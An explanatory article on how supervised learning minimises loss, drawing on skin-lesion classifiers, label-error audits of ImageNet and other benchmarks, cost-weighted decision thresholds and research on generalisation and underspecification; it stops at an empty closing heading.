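# How supervised learning optimises predictions, and where its errors differ from human errors

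## What supervised learning is and what counts as an error

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to predict an output from an input, using examples that include the correct output. People use it to build spam filters, handwriting readers, programs that estimate house prices, and many systems that read medical images. A program trained this way can match or exceed human accuracy on a task and still fail on cases that almost any person would get right.

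### The parts of a classifier

One example of supervised learning is a program that sorts photographs of pigmented skin lesions by diagnosis. *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images* (Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler, 2018) presents 10,015 such photographs from a university clinic in Vienna and a skin cancer practice in Queensland. Each has one of seven diagnoses, including melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and melanocytic nevus (the common mole). The photograph is the input, and the diagnosis is the label, meaning the output recorded as correct for that example.

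The model is a mathematical function that takes in the colour values of the pixels and gives out seven numbers, one per diagnosis, which add up to one and which people read as probabilities. The diagnosis with the highest number is the model's prediction. The function's output for a given image depends on its parameters, which are adjustable numbers. An image network typically has millions of them. A loss function measures how far the output is from the label as a single number, and training changes the parameters little by little so that the average loss over the training set falls. Any rule the finished model follows is contained in its parameters, and nobody writes in a rule about ragged borders or uneven colour.

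Training can start with parameters learned from other data. *The Possibility of Deep Learning-Based, Computer-Aided Skin Tumor Classifiers* describes how Esteva and colleagues built a well-known lesion classifier in 2017. They took a network already trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million everyday photographs in 1,000 classes, and trained it further on 129,450 pictures of skin. This second round of training is called fine-tuning.

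A low loss on the training photographs is weak evidence that a model is good, because a network with enough parameters can memorise them. Developers therefore keep some labelled examples out of training and measure the model on this held-out test set. *Multimodal skin lesion classification for early cancer diagnosis using deep learning*, for example, used 770 of HAM10000's melanoma images for training and 343 for testing. Accuracy is the share of test cases the model gets right, and the error rate is the share it gets wrong. Performance on cases outside the training data is called generalisation.

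HAM10000 contains several photographs of some lesions, so dividing it by photograph can put one picture of a mole in the training set and another in the test set. The test then partly measures memorisation. *The Development of a Skin Cancer Classification System for Pigmented Skin Lesions* describes a division by patient, with one image from each of 666 patients for testing and 4,732 images from the other 2,885 patients for training. On that test, the model chose the correct diagnosis out of six in 86.2% of cases, compared with 79.5% for ten board-certified dermatologists and 75.1% for ten trainees.

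All of this is classification, where the label comes from a fixed list. In regression, the label is a quantity. For example, pathologists measure the depth of a melanoma in millimetres because the risk of spread rises with depth, and a model could be trained to estimate that depth from a photograph. Its estimate could be nearly right, off by a tenth of a millimetre, or badly wrong, off by three millimetres, so a suitable loss grows with the distance between the estimate and the measured depth.

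### Language models have the same setup

The first training stage of a language model has this form too. The input is a stretch of text, and the label is the word that came next in it (strictly, the next token, which may be only a piece of a word). The model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, the loss depends on the probability it gave to the word that did come next, and training lowers the average loss. Researchers usually call this stage self-supervised because the labels come from the text itself and no person has to write them. The label is therefore whatever the writer of the document put there, even if it is the wrong date for a battle.

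Developers then usually fine-tune the model on requests paired with good replies, which it learns to reproduce. This is supervised learning in the strict sense, because someone has chosen the correct output for each input. Researchers now use the same two steps in dermatology. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, first trained a network on over 2 million skin images by self-supervised learning, then on labelled cases. With a tenth of the labelled data, the network often did better than earlier models.

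Today's leading language models also go through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer, the answer receives a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This does not require a recorded correct output. So not everything these models do comes from supervised learning, although much of what reinforcement learning builds on comes from the earlier stages.

### Three meanings of "error"

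The error rate on a test set measures how often a program's predictions disagree with the labels. A patient who hears that a program is wrong in 14% of cases will probably think it is wrong about 14% of lesions, and a doctor will also want to know how the mistakes affected people. The rate of disagreement with the labels can differ considerably from both the rate of mistakes about lesions and the harm those mistakes cause.

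For more than half of the lesions in HAM10000, the label comes from a pathologist's examination of the excised tissue under a microscope. Some benign growths on the face were confirmed with a special microscope that works on living skin. For some moles, Tschandl and colleagues accepted a lack of change over three follow-up visits, or over a year and a half, as evidence that the mole was harmless. For typical benign cases with none of this evidence, the label is the opinion of two of the researchers, who had to reach the same clear diagnosis independently. A model that matches a label of this last kind has matched the judgement of two dermatologists, which is very likely right but was not checked against excised tissue. The collection also leaves out lesions with ambiguous pathology reports, so a test on it is probably easier than diagnosis in a clinic, for doctors as well as for models.

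Examining tissue under a microscope does not always settle the diagnosis either. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma* (Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues, 2025), eight expert pathologists independently reviewed 792 suspicious lesions from eight German hospitals. All eight agreed on 53.5% of the lesions, and at least five agreed on 90.9%. For melanomas that had not yet invaded deeper tissue, all eight agreed on only 10 of 73 cases. The panel's verdict differed from that of the hospital's own pathologist in 14.9% of cases.

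Suppose the hospital diagnoses were the labels of a test set. A model that reproduced the panel's verdict on every lesion would have an error rate of 14.9%. Some of these would be real errors, since the panel worked without the additional tissue stains that can help with difficult cases. But in 11 cases, all eight experts independently made the same diagnosis, and it differed from the hospital's.

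Diagnostic criteria also change over time. *Melanoma Diagnosis in the Mihm Era* describes a study at Massachusetts General Hospital in which pathologists reread old cases without knowing the first diagnosis. They diagnosed melanoma in about a third of the growths that had been classed as atypical moles twenty years earlier. The article treats this as evidence that the definition of melanoma has become too wide, which would make the older labels the better ones. Either way, labels depend on the criteria in use when they were made, and the HAM10000 photographs span twenty years.

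A plain error rate doesn't measure how much harm each mistake does. In the HAM10000 collection, 6,705 of the 10,015 images show ordinary moles, so a program that always answered "mole" would be right on 67% of the images and miss all 1,113 images of melanoma. Confusing two harmless growths does the patient little harm, while sending someone home with a melanoma can be fatal, but the error rate counts each as one mistake. Ordinary training also treats them alike unless the developers weight the mistakes differently.

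*A reinforcement learning model for AI-based decision support in skin cancer* describes a model trained with tables of rewards and penalties that experts drew up for different diagnostic errors. The model's sensitivity for melanoma (the share of actual melanomas it identified) was 79.5%, against 61.4% for a model trained with plain supervised learning, with no loss of overall accuracy. A version that only adjusted the decision threshold also did better than the plain model. This suggests that the plain model had learned a good deal about melanoma that its answers did not use, because its training treated a missed melanoma as no worse than any other mistake.

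### How often the labels are wrong

Some labels in standard test sets are wrong, though researchers long treated them as correct. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, checked ten widely used sets of images, text and audio. Their software flagged examples where a trained model assigned the given label a low probability. Five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged example or, in the largest sets, each example in a sample of those flagged. If fewer than three of the five supported the given label, it counted as an error. The error rate averaged at least 3.3% across the ten sets, and ranged from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to about 10% for a set of quick sketches. In ImageNet's validation set, which most researchers use as its test set, this process confirmed 2,916 errors among 50,000 images, or about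 6%.

These figures are lower bounds, since nobody checked the examples that the software did not flag. Newer audits suggest that the true error rates are well above them. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had seven trained annotators relabel the same 50,000 ImageNet images from scratch, and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. One photograph labelled "pier" shows a suspension bridge. A third of the images show objects from more than one class, and 3.8% show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. The original label usually came from the search query that retrieved the picture.

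*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a test set of scanned documents, directly compares human review with the automated method that Northcutt and colleagues had used. Human reviewers found a wrong or doubtful label on 11.8% of the pages. The automated method put the error rate at between 2.0% and 6.0%, and it caught at most 22.8% of the wrong labels. It misses errors because its confidence scores come from a model trained on the labels being audited. If the labellers repeatedly made the same mistake, the model will have learned it and will give the wrong label a high probability, so the method won't flag it.

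Wrong labels make it harder to see where models fail, because they are concentrated among the images that look hardest. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) tested 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels on the relabelled images and found 1,892 that all 66 got wrong according to the original labels. Among those with a definite verdict from the annotators, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% in the whole set. For 71% of them, at least one model had named something that is in the picture. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object that no model recognised. The exact shares depend on which relabelling is used. Guo used two, which agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images, but the second gives an even higher share of wrong labels among these shared failures (69%).

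Random mistakes in the training labels leave a model little to learn because they don't repeat. But if labellers consistently confuse two species of snake, the model gets a lower loss by reproducing the confusion. Northcutt and colleagues found signs of this when they looked only at mislabelled test images for which people had agreed on a better label. Larger networks matched the original wrong label on these images more often than smaller ones did, and the corrected label less often. The effect was too small to change the ranking of models on ImageNet as it stands, but it could matter on data with more wrong labels.

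Volkov and colleagues also report results consistent with a classifier learning ImageNet's mistakes along with its classes. On images with one valid label, where the old label was right, EVA-02, a leading classifier trained on ImageNet's labels, scored 96.9%, and the general-purpose language model GPT-5.4 scored 80.9%. Where the old label was wrong, EVA-02 scored 35.6% and GPT-5.4 scored 46.1%. Part of this reversal may have arisen because the annotators could see suggestions from language models while they checked their work. In medicine, software trained on a hospital's misdiagnoses would learn to repeat them in the same way, a risk that Haggenmüller and colleagues raise for melanoma.

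Even with perfect labels, error rates would not show whether models and people fail on the same cases. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians* lists the result of Esteva and colleagues' network on a test with nine categories of skin disease. The network's accuracy was 55.4%, against 54.15% for dermatologists. At those rates, out of a thousand lesions the network would get about 446 wrong and a dermatologist about 459. These could be almost entirely the same lesions, in which case a dermatologist who checked the network's answers would catch almost none of its mistakes. Since the two numbers add up to less than a thousand, there could also be no overlap at all, and the dermatologist would then have the right answer every time the network was wrong.

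## How training adjusts parameters to lower the loss

Statisticians have a name for making the average training loss as low as possible: empirical risk minimisation. "Risk" is their word for expected loss, and "empirical" means that they calculate it from the examples they have. With n examples, the quantity to minimise is

(loss on example 1 + loss on example 2 + … + loss on example n) / n

The goal of training is a low average loss over the whole population of cases that the examples came from, which nobody can calculate because nobody has all the cases. Van der Laan's *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) treats the training average as a stand-in for this population average, and how closely the two match depends partly on the number of examples. The search also covers only the functions that the chosen model can express. For instance, a model that just adds up weighted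 inputs cannot express a rule in which two signs matter only when they occur together.

### Squared error and cross-entropy

In regression, the usual loss is squared error, the square of the difference between the estimate and the label. If a pathologist measured a melanoma at 1.0 millimetre and the model estimated 1.5, the squared error is 0.25. An estimate of 3.0 is off by four times as much, but its squared error is 4, which is sixteen times as large.

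Suppose three lesions look identical in photographs but are 0.4, 0.4 and 2.2 millimetres deep. The model has to give all three the same estimate, and the total squared error is lowest when that estimate is their mean depth, 1.0 millimetre, although none of the lesions has that depth. Van der Laan states the general result that squared error over the population is lowest when the prediction for each input is the average label among cases with that input.

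In classification, the usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.105, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.693, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.605. The loss grows without limit as the probability of the correct label approaches zero, so a mistake made with high confidence has a much higher loss than one made with low confidence.

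### One step by hand

A logistic model is about the simplest classifier trained this way. It multiplies each input number by a weight, adds the results to get a score z, and turns the score into a probability with the formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, large positive scores give probabilities near 1, and large negative scores give probabilities near 0.

Suppose two numbers, 1 and 2, describe a lesion, the label is 1 (for melanoma), and both weights start at zero. The score is then zero, the prediction is 0.5, and the loss is 0.693.

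To lower the loss, the program needs to know how it would respond to a small change in each weight. The list of these rates of change is the gradient. The chain rule of calculus gives it as a product of simpler rates. When the label is 1, the loss changes with the probability at a rate of −1/p, the probability changes with the score at a rate of p(1 − p), and the score changes with each weight at a rate equal to the input number that the weight multiplies. The product is (p − 1) × input. The same working for a label of 0 gives p × input, so one formula covers both cases:

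gradient = (prediction − label) × input

For the lesion, the gradient is (0.5 − 1) × (1, 2) = (−0.5, −1). Both values are negative, so raising either weight would lower the loss. Gradient descent multiplies each weight's gradient by a chosen step size, also called the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weight. With a step size of 0.5, the weights go from (0, 0) to (0.25, 0.5). The score is now 0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.25, the prediction is 0.777, and the loss is 0.252.

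The gap between prediction and label is now smaller, so a second step moves the weights less, to about (0.36, 0.72), and the loss falls to 0.152. If this were the only example, the weights would keep growing and the loss would slowly approach zero. With many examples, some move the same weights in the opposite direction, and training tends towards values where these effects balance.

The step size, or learning rate, affects whether training lowers the loss and how quickly. Suppose a model's only parameter is its estimate of a depth, the label is 1 millimetre and the estimate starts at 0. The gradient of the squared error is 2 × (estimate − label), which is −2 at the start. A step size of 0.5 takes the estimate straight to 1. A step size of 1.5 takes it to 3 and then to −3, and the error doubles with every step. If the step size is too small, training takes very long. *Statistical Machine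 Learning for Astronomy* (2025), a textbook, notes that practitioners therefore vary the learning rate over the course of training.

### Gradients through many layers

An image network has many layers, each of which takes in the numbers produced by the one before, so a weight in an early layer affects the loss only through all the layers after it. One simple way to find the weight's gradient is to change the weight slightly, run the network again and see how the loss moves. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the mathematician Yu. E. Nesterov's work, points out that finding the gradients for n parameters this way takes n + 1 runs, so a network with a million parameters would need a million and one runs for a single step. The results would also be inexact, because very small changes lead to rounding error and larger ones give only a rough approximation of the slope.

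Backpropagation finds the whole gradient with one pass forward through the network and one pass back. In a simple example, a network has two layers with one weight in each. The input is 1, the first weight is 2, the second weight is 0.5 and the label is 1. On the forward pass, the program computes and stores the first layer's output, 2 × 1 = 2, the second layer's score, 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the prediction, 0.731.

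The backward pass begins with the rate at which the loss changes with the score, which is prediction − label, or −0.269. Multiplying this by the first layer's stored output, 2, gives the gradient for the second weight, −0.538. Multiplying −0.269 by the second weight, 0.5, gives −0.134, the rate at which the loss changes with the first layer's output. Multiplying that by the input, 1, gives the gradient for the first weight, also −0.134. In a deeper network, the program repeats these steps backward through the layers, reusing at each layer the result from the layer after it. Real networks also apply a simple nonlinear function between layers, and its rate of change becomes another factor in the product.

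*Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) estimates that this method typically takes two to three times as much computation as evaluating the function once, and *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) estimates about four to five times as much. In both estimates, the multiple stays the same however many parameters there are, so it is practical to train networks with millions of them. The method needs more memory, because the program has to keep the numbers from the forward pass until the backward pass uses them.

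*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) made backpropagation well known among people who build neural networks. The paper describes training networks with hidden units, which lie between the input and the output and have no labels of their own. As the weights changed, these units came to represent important features of the task. Nobody has to program an image network to look for edges or colours, because it learns whatever intermediate features help to lower the loss.

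### Why training uses small random batches

The gradient of the average loss is the average of the gradients for the individual examples. To calculate it exactly for ImageNet, a program would have to run 1.28 million photographs forward and backward through the network before each step. Much of that work would be redundant. If a training set contained ten copies of the same thousand examples, averaging over all of it would take ten times as long as averaging over one copy and give the same answer. Real examples are rarely exact copies, but *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) argues that large data sets contain enough near-repetition that using every example at every step is inefficient.

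Training programs draw a small random batch, often a few dozen or a few hundred examples, average the gradient over it, adjust the parameters, and repeat with another batch. This is called mini-batch stochastic gradient descent, where "stochastic" refers to the random draw. The batch gradient is right on average, but any single one is noisy. According to *DIVEBATCH* (2025), the variance of the estimate is inversely proportional to the batch size, while the number of calculations is proportional to it. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so increasing the batch from 100 examples to 10,000 reduces the error to a tenth but requires a hundred times as many calculations.

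Computers can process the examples in a batch in parallel, which favours larger batches up to a point. *Adaptive Batch Sizes Using Non-Euclidean Gradient Noise Scales* (2026) explains that beyond this point, which researchers call the critical batch size, adding examples brings little further benefit per step.

The noise may even help, because a deep network's average loss has many valleys and a procedure that only goes downhill can get stuck in a shallow one. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* illustrates this with a simulated five-valley loss and random noise added to each gradient. Most runs with a large learning rate ended in the deepest valley, while few with a small one did, because larger random movements carried the runs over the barriers between valleys. This is a toy problem, and real training is not guaranteed to find the lowest possible loss. Developers usually settle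 for parameters whose loss is low enough to be useful.

### The prediction with the lowest loss

Suppose 100 people look at a blurry picture of an animal. Seventy label it "dog", thirty label it "cat", and all 100 labels go into the training data. If p is the probability that the model gives to "dog", the average cross-entropy over these labels is

L(p) = −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

The rate of change of L is −0.7/p + 0.3/(1 − p). Setting this to zero gives 0.7(1 − p) = 0.3p, so p = 0.7. This is the minimum because the rate is negative for every smaller p and positive for every larger one. The gradient formula gives the same result. Each "dog" label contributes p − 1 and each "cat" label contributes p, so the average is 0.7(p − 1) + 0.3p = p − 0.7, which is zero when p = 0.7.

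With "dog" as 1 and "cat" as 0, the average squared error is also lowest when the prediction p is 0.7. It equals 0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p², or 0.21 + (p − 0.7)², and the second term is zero only when p = 0.7. *Dynamics to decision* (2026) rearranges the formula in the same way to prove that, for any share of "dog" labels, the error is lowest when p equals that share.

The error rate is the average of a third loss, 0–1 loss, which is one for a wrong answer and zero for a right one. For any value of p above 0.5, the model's answer is "dog", which doesn't match 30 of the 100 labels.

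| Probability given to "dog" | Average cross-entropy | Average squared error | Average 0–1 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.950 | 0.370 | 0.7 |
| 0.6 | 0.632 | 0.220 | 0.3 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.210 | 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.765 | 0.250 | 0.3 |
| 0.99 | 1.389 | 0.294 | 0.3 |

Under 0–1 loss, a model does best by giving the majority answer, and one that is 99% sure of "dog" scores the same as one that is 70% sure. This loss is also useless for gradient descent, because a small change in a weight almost never changes the answer, which makes the gradient zero nearly everywhere. Developers usually train with cross-entropy instead and report the error rate afterwards.

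The 0.7 is a share of labels, so it would be the same even if the animal were actually a fox. Likewise, if a certain word follows a phrase 70% of the time in a language model's training text, the loss is lowest when the model gives that word a probability of 0.7 after that phrase.

### When only the majority label survives

Most data sets do not keep all 100 labels. Developers often record only the majority answer, which for the blurry picture is "dog". Cross-entropy for that picture then keeps falling as p rises to 1, and the data set contains no record that thirty people saw a cat.

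Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, compared networks trained on the usual single label per image with networks trained on the full spread of human answers. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes such as cat, dog and truck, and gathered 511,400 human judgements on its 10,000 test images, about 51 per image. They then trained eight kinds of network on these images in both ways. On other CIFAR-10 images, training on the spread of answers raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% and cut cross-entropy from 0.7 to 0.5. It also made the networks much less confident when they were wrong, but only slightly less confident when they were right.

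A network can learn these proportions even if it gets only one label per image at a time. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) trained one set of networks on the full spread of human answers for each image. They trained another set on a single label per image, drawn at random from those answers and redrawn on every pass through the data. The expected loss is the same in both cases, since 70% of the draws for the blurry picture would be "dog". Accuracy was 86.9% with the full spread and 87.0% with single draws, compared with 85.7% for networks trained on majority labels. Cross-entropy against the human answers was 0.51 for both methods and 0.73 for majority labels.

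Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, made a similar comparison on hard CIFAR-10 images and two collections of text, one about whether a sentence follows from another and one about politeness. Training on all the answers brought the models' probabilities closer to the human ones on all three data sets. Accuracy rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on the first text collection and did not change detectably on the other two data sets. Across these experiments, using majority labels instead of all the answers reduced accuracy only a little, and its main effect was to lose information about which cases people find ambiguous.

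A trained network may not reach the minimum, even when we know where it lies. If each image has one label, a large network can memorise the labels and push the probability it gives each label towards one. This lowers the training loss further but can make the network overconfident on new images.

### What the average leaves out

The loss depends only on the prediction and the label, so two models that give the same probabilities get the same loss, even if one relies on the lesion and the other on something in the background. When several cues predict the label, nothing in the gradient formula favours the ones a doctor would use. In the worked example, the second weight rose twice as far as the first because its input number was twice as large, and it would have risen just as far if that number had recorded which camera took the photograph.

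Averaging also gives rare cases little influence. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) trained networks on a collection of chest X-rays in which 0.3% of the training images were labelled pneumonia. A program that ignored the X-ray and gave every patient a 0.3% chance of pneumonia would have an average cross-entropy of only about 0.02, compared with 0.69 for a program that always answered 50%. Learning to recognise pneumonia perfectly could lower the average by no more than that 0.02.

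Some methods can produce a model that never predicts a rare class. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) describes this in C4.5, a program that builds decision trees, which classify each case through a series of questions. C4.5 then removes branches that don't seem worth keeping. When all classes but one are rare, it often removes every branch and assigns every case to the common class.

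### Choosing a threshold when mistakes differ in cost

When a loss ignores the fact that some errors do more harm than others, one remedy is to train the model as usual and weigh the harms later, when someone uses the predicted probability to make a decision.

Suppose a false alarm does 1 unit of harm, a missed disease does 20, and a correct decision does none. Let p be the probability that a patient has the disease. Raising the alarm does harm only if the patient is healthy, so its expected harm is 1 − p. Sending the patient home does harm only if the patient is ill, so its expected harm is 20p. Raising the alarm does less expected harm when 1 − p < 20p, or when p is above 1/21 (about 0.048).

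If each false alarm adds 1 to the loss and each missed case adds 20, the better decision depends on how likely disease is. For 1,000 patients who each have a 5% chance of disease, raising the alarm for all of them would cause 950 false alarms, for a loss of 950, while sending them all home would miss 50 cases, for a loss of 1,000. At a 4% chance, the losses would be 960 and 800, so sending them home would be better.

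In general, the threshold is the harm of a false alarm divided by the sum of the harms of a false alarm and a missed case. Choosing the more probable answer amounts to a threshold of 0.5, which is right only when both mistakes are equally bad. With more than two possible diagnoses, the rule is to choose the one with the lowest expected harm, which, as Elkan stresses, need not be the most probable one. His example is a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate. People have to weigh the harms to set their ratio, since the labels contain no information about it.

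The other remedy is to give the more serious error more weight during training. A developer could multiply the loss on every diseased patient by 20, or keep only one in 20 of the healthy examples. Elkan worked out how far to change the balance of examples for any given threshold, but argued that doing so has little effect on the classifiers that standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods produce. He recommended training on the data as they are and accounting for the difference in seriousness afterwards.

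Autor and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for neural networks. They trained some networks with a loss that gave pneumonia 99 times the weight of any other class. They trained others with ordinary cross-entropy, then adjusted the predicted probabilities for the same weights. The second method had a lower weighted loss for pneumonia in every run, averaging 0.749 against 0.805, even though the first was trained on that loss. It also had a lower average weighted loss for three other findings on chest X-rays and in two tests with everyday images. The two methods differed less in their final decisions, and for two of the chest findings they did not differ at all.

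Autor and colleagues' explanation is that heavy weights shrink the differences between patients' predictions. With a weight of 99, the prediction with the lowest weighted loss is 0.92 for a patient who has a 10% chance of pneumonia and 0.99 for a patient who has a 50% chance. Telling these two patients apart hardly changes the loss, so training does little to improve the distinction. They allow that weighting might work better on tasks where the early learning is very easy, and they tested only two kinds of task. Still, accounting for the harms after training also has a practical advantage, because a hospital that revises its view of them can move the threshold without training a new model.

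This kind of threshold works only if the probabilities are accurate. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) gives an example from osteoarthritis screening, where a missed case counts as twice as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold is 1/3. One group of patients has a 40% chance of the disease, so the model should flag them. But an overconfident model, which pushes its probabilities too far towards zero or one, puts their chance at 23%. This is below the threshold, so the model misses them, just as it would have with a threshold of 0.5.

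## Why a trained model works on new cases, and when it stops working

Training lowers the loss on existing examples, but a hospital needs good predictions for new patients. A pattern that holds across thousands of training cases will usually hold for new patients too, if both groups are random draws from the same population, which researchers call the training distribution. If the hospital starts accepting photographs that patients take at home on their phones, the new cases come from a different distribution, and the earlier results no longer guarantee anything about them.

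### What a test score guarantees

Suppose developers measure a finished model on n test cases that played no part in training. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits the chance that the measured error rate differs from the true rate in the population by more than some margin m:

chance of a larger difference ≤ 2e^(−2nm²)

For 95% confidence, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for the margin:

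m = √(ln 40 / 2n)

With 10,000 test cases, the margin is √(3.69 / 20,000) = 0.0136, so the measured error rate lies within about 1.4 percentage points of the true one. For a test on 666 patients, like the one for the skin cancer classifier described earlier, the margin is 5.3 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

The formula doesn't depend on the model's size or how it works, so it holds for a network with millions of parameters as well as for a short checklist. It requires the test cases to be independent random draws from the population on which people will use the model. The model must also be final before anyone sees its test results.

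The guarantee covers only the average error rate, not which cases the model gets wrong. If 1% of patients have a rare form of a disease, about 100 of them would appear among 10,000 test cases, and the margin for the error rate on those 100 alone would be 13.6 percentage points.

### Networks that can memorise any labels

The error rate on the training examples needs a wider margin, because training chose the parameters to suit those examples. Suppose the program picks the best of M candidate models listed in advance. The chance that at least one of them has a misleading training error is at most M times the chance for one model, so the margin becomes √(ln(40M) / 2n). With n = 10,000 examples and M = 1,000,000 candidates, the margin is 3.0 percentage points. This is the classical reason for trusting a simple model that fits its training data well.

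For a neural network, the candidates are all the possible settings of its parameters. A network with 1.65 million parameters, each stored in 32 bits, has so many possible settings that the margin on 50,000 training examples is about 1,900 percentage points. Since an error rate cannot exceed 100%, the formula puts no useful limit on this network's error rate on new cases.

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed that this is more than a weakness of the formula. They trained a network of that size on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. With the real labels, it fitted every training image and classified 85.75% of the test images correctly. When they replaced every training label with a random one, the same network again fitted every training image but classified only 9.78% of the test images correctly, no better than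 guessing among the ten classes. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95.20% of more than a million random labels.

They also proved that a simple two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can reproduce any set of labels on n examples of d numbers each. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, this comes to about 103,000 parameters, a sixteenth of what their network had.

Developers can discourage memorising, for example by training on randomly cropped copies of each image or adding a penalty for large weights. Using both raised the network's test accuracy on real labels from 85.75% to 89.05%, so most of its ability to generalise did not depend on them.

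The network could express the same range of functions in both experiments, so that range cannot explain why the test error was 14% in one and 90% in the other. The explanation has to involve the data and the way training searches for parameters.

### What training prefers

Trained networks work on new cases partly because of the order in which they learn. Networks often learn simpler structure before they fit noise, according to *Memorization in image classification* (2026), which cites *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) for the finding. With real labels, this simpler structure also applies to new images.

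Gradient descent also favours some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. Suppose a model multiplies two inputs by their weights and adds the results, and its only training example has inputs 1 and 2 and the label 5. The weights (5, 0), (1, 2) and (−95, 50) all fit perfectly. Each gradient step changes the weights by a multiple of the input (1, 2), so if the weights start at (0, 0), the second is always twice the first. Of the weights that meet this condition, only (1, 2) fits the example.

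This pair also has the smallest sum of squares of all the weights that fit. Its sum is 5, compared with 25 for (5, 0) and 11,525 for (−95, 50). If a new case has inputs 1.1 and 2, the weights (1, 2) predict 5.1, while (−95, 50) predict −4.5. With small weights, a small change in the input changes the prediction only slightly, which is usually what people want.

Zhang and colleagues pointed out this preference for small weights in linear models but noted that it does not explain why some network designs generalise better than others.

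The same tendency helps explain double descent, a pattern researchers have often found in which test error falls, rises, then falls again as a model gets larger. Older theory covers only the first fall and the rise. Error falls because a larger model can express more of the real pattern, then rises because the model also fits the noise. Error peaks near the size at which the model can only just fit all the training data. In a linear model of that size, about one setting of the weights fits everything, including the noise, and that setting often has very large weights. A larger model has many settings that fit, and gradient descent tends towards one with small weights.

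Fitting noisy data perfectly can make a model's predictions worse. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) distinguishes benign overfitting, where the model is still right almost everywhere, from tempered overfitting, where it is roughly right but clearly worse because it fitted the noise. Zhang and colleagues' results with partly random labels look like tempered overfitting. The networks fitted all the labels, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

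Researchers still disagree about how much of deep networks' success on new cases remains unexplained. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) concluded that nobody had yet given a satisfactory explanation. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) reproduces benign overfitting and double descent in simple linear models, and argues that decades-old frameworks can explain them. Its central idea is a soft preference for simpler solutions in a model that can still fit almost anything. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that the classical theorems are correct but do not address deep networks. The preprint *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) derives benign overfitting, double descent and the preference for small weights from a single formula.

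It therefore seems settled that models, including those that aren't neural networks, can memorise noise and still predict well. It is much less clear how to predict a particular network's performance on a particular task, so developers still rely on held-out tests.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour elsewhere

If many parameter settings fit the training data, several may also do equally well on a held-out test. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it could produce many models with about the same test score. Those models can behave very differently under new conditions, and the test gives no reason to prefer one of them.

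Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which sets chance details such as the starting weights. All 50 scored close to 75.9% on the usual test, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test images, the standard deviation was about 2.4 points.

The team also used ObjectNet, a collection of photographs that show familiar objects in varied settings and positions. Two copies of the network typically gave different answers on 24.5% of ordinary ImageNet images from the same classes, and on 50.9% of ObjectNet images. Some of this increase is expected, because the copies were right on only 26% of ObjectNet images and there are many ways to be wrong. But their accuracy on ObjectNet also varied more than chance would produce, so some copies were better than others at handling the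 new conditions. A mismatch between the training data and the new images is therefore not the whole problem, because it should have made copies trained in the same way fail in the same way.

The problem also affects medical models. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, then tested them on a type of camera absent from the training data. Performance varied more between copies on the new camera than on the standard test. Two of the copies predicted probabilities that matched the actual rates of disease about equally well on the four familiar camera types, but on the fifth, one matched them markedly better than the other. A hospital's threshold for referring patients could therefore work with one copy but fail with the other when the hospital started using a new type of camera.

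Simple models have the same weakness. In another experiment, the team built 1,000 linear models that predict pressure inside the eye from genetic data, each using a different selection from groups of closely correlated genetic variants. Their error rates were similar among British participants but varied far more among other participants, and a model's rank in the first group barely predicted its rank in the second (a correlation of 0.135).

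Random labels produce an extreme version of this. *Memorization in image classification* reports that networks which perfectly memorise the same random labels produce the same outputs on the training images but substantially different outputs on new ones. The labels contain no pattern that applies to new images, so the training data do not determine what the network should output for them.

More test cases from the same distribution would not reveal these differences. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing directly for each behaviour that matters, for example by including photographs from every camera a clinic might use.

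### Rebuilding the ImageNet test

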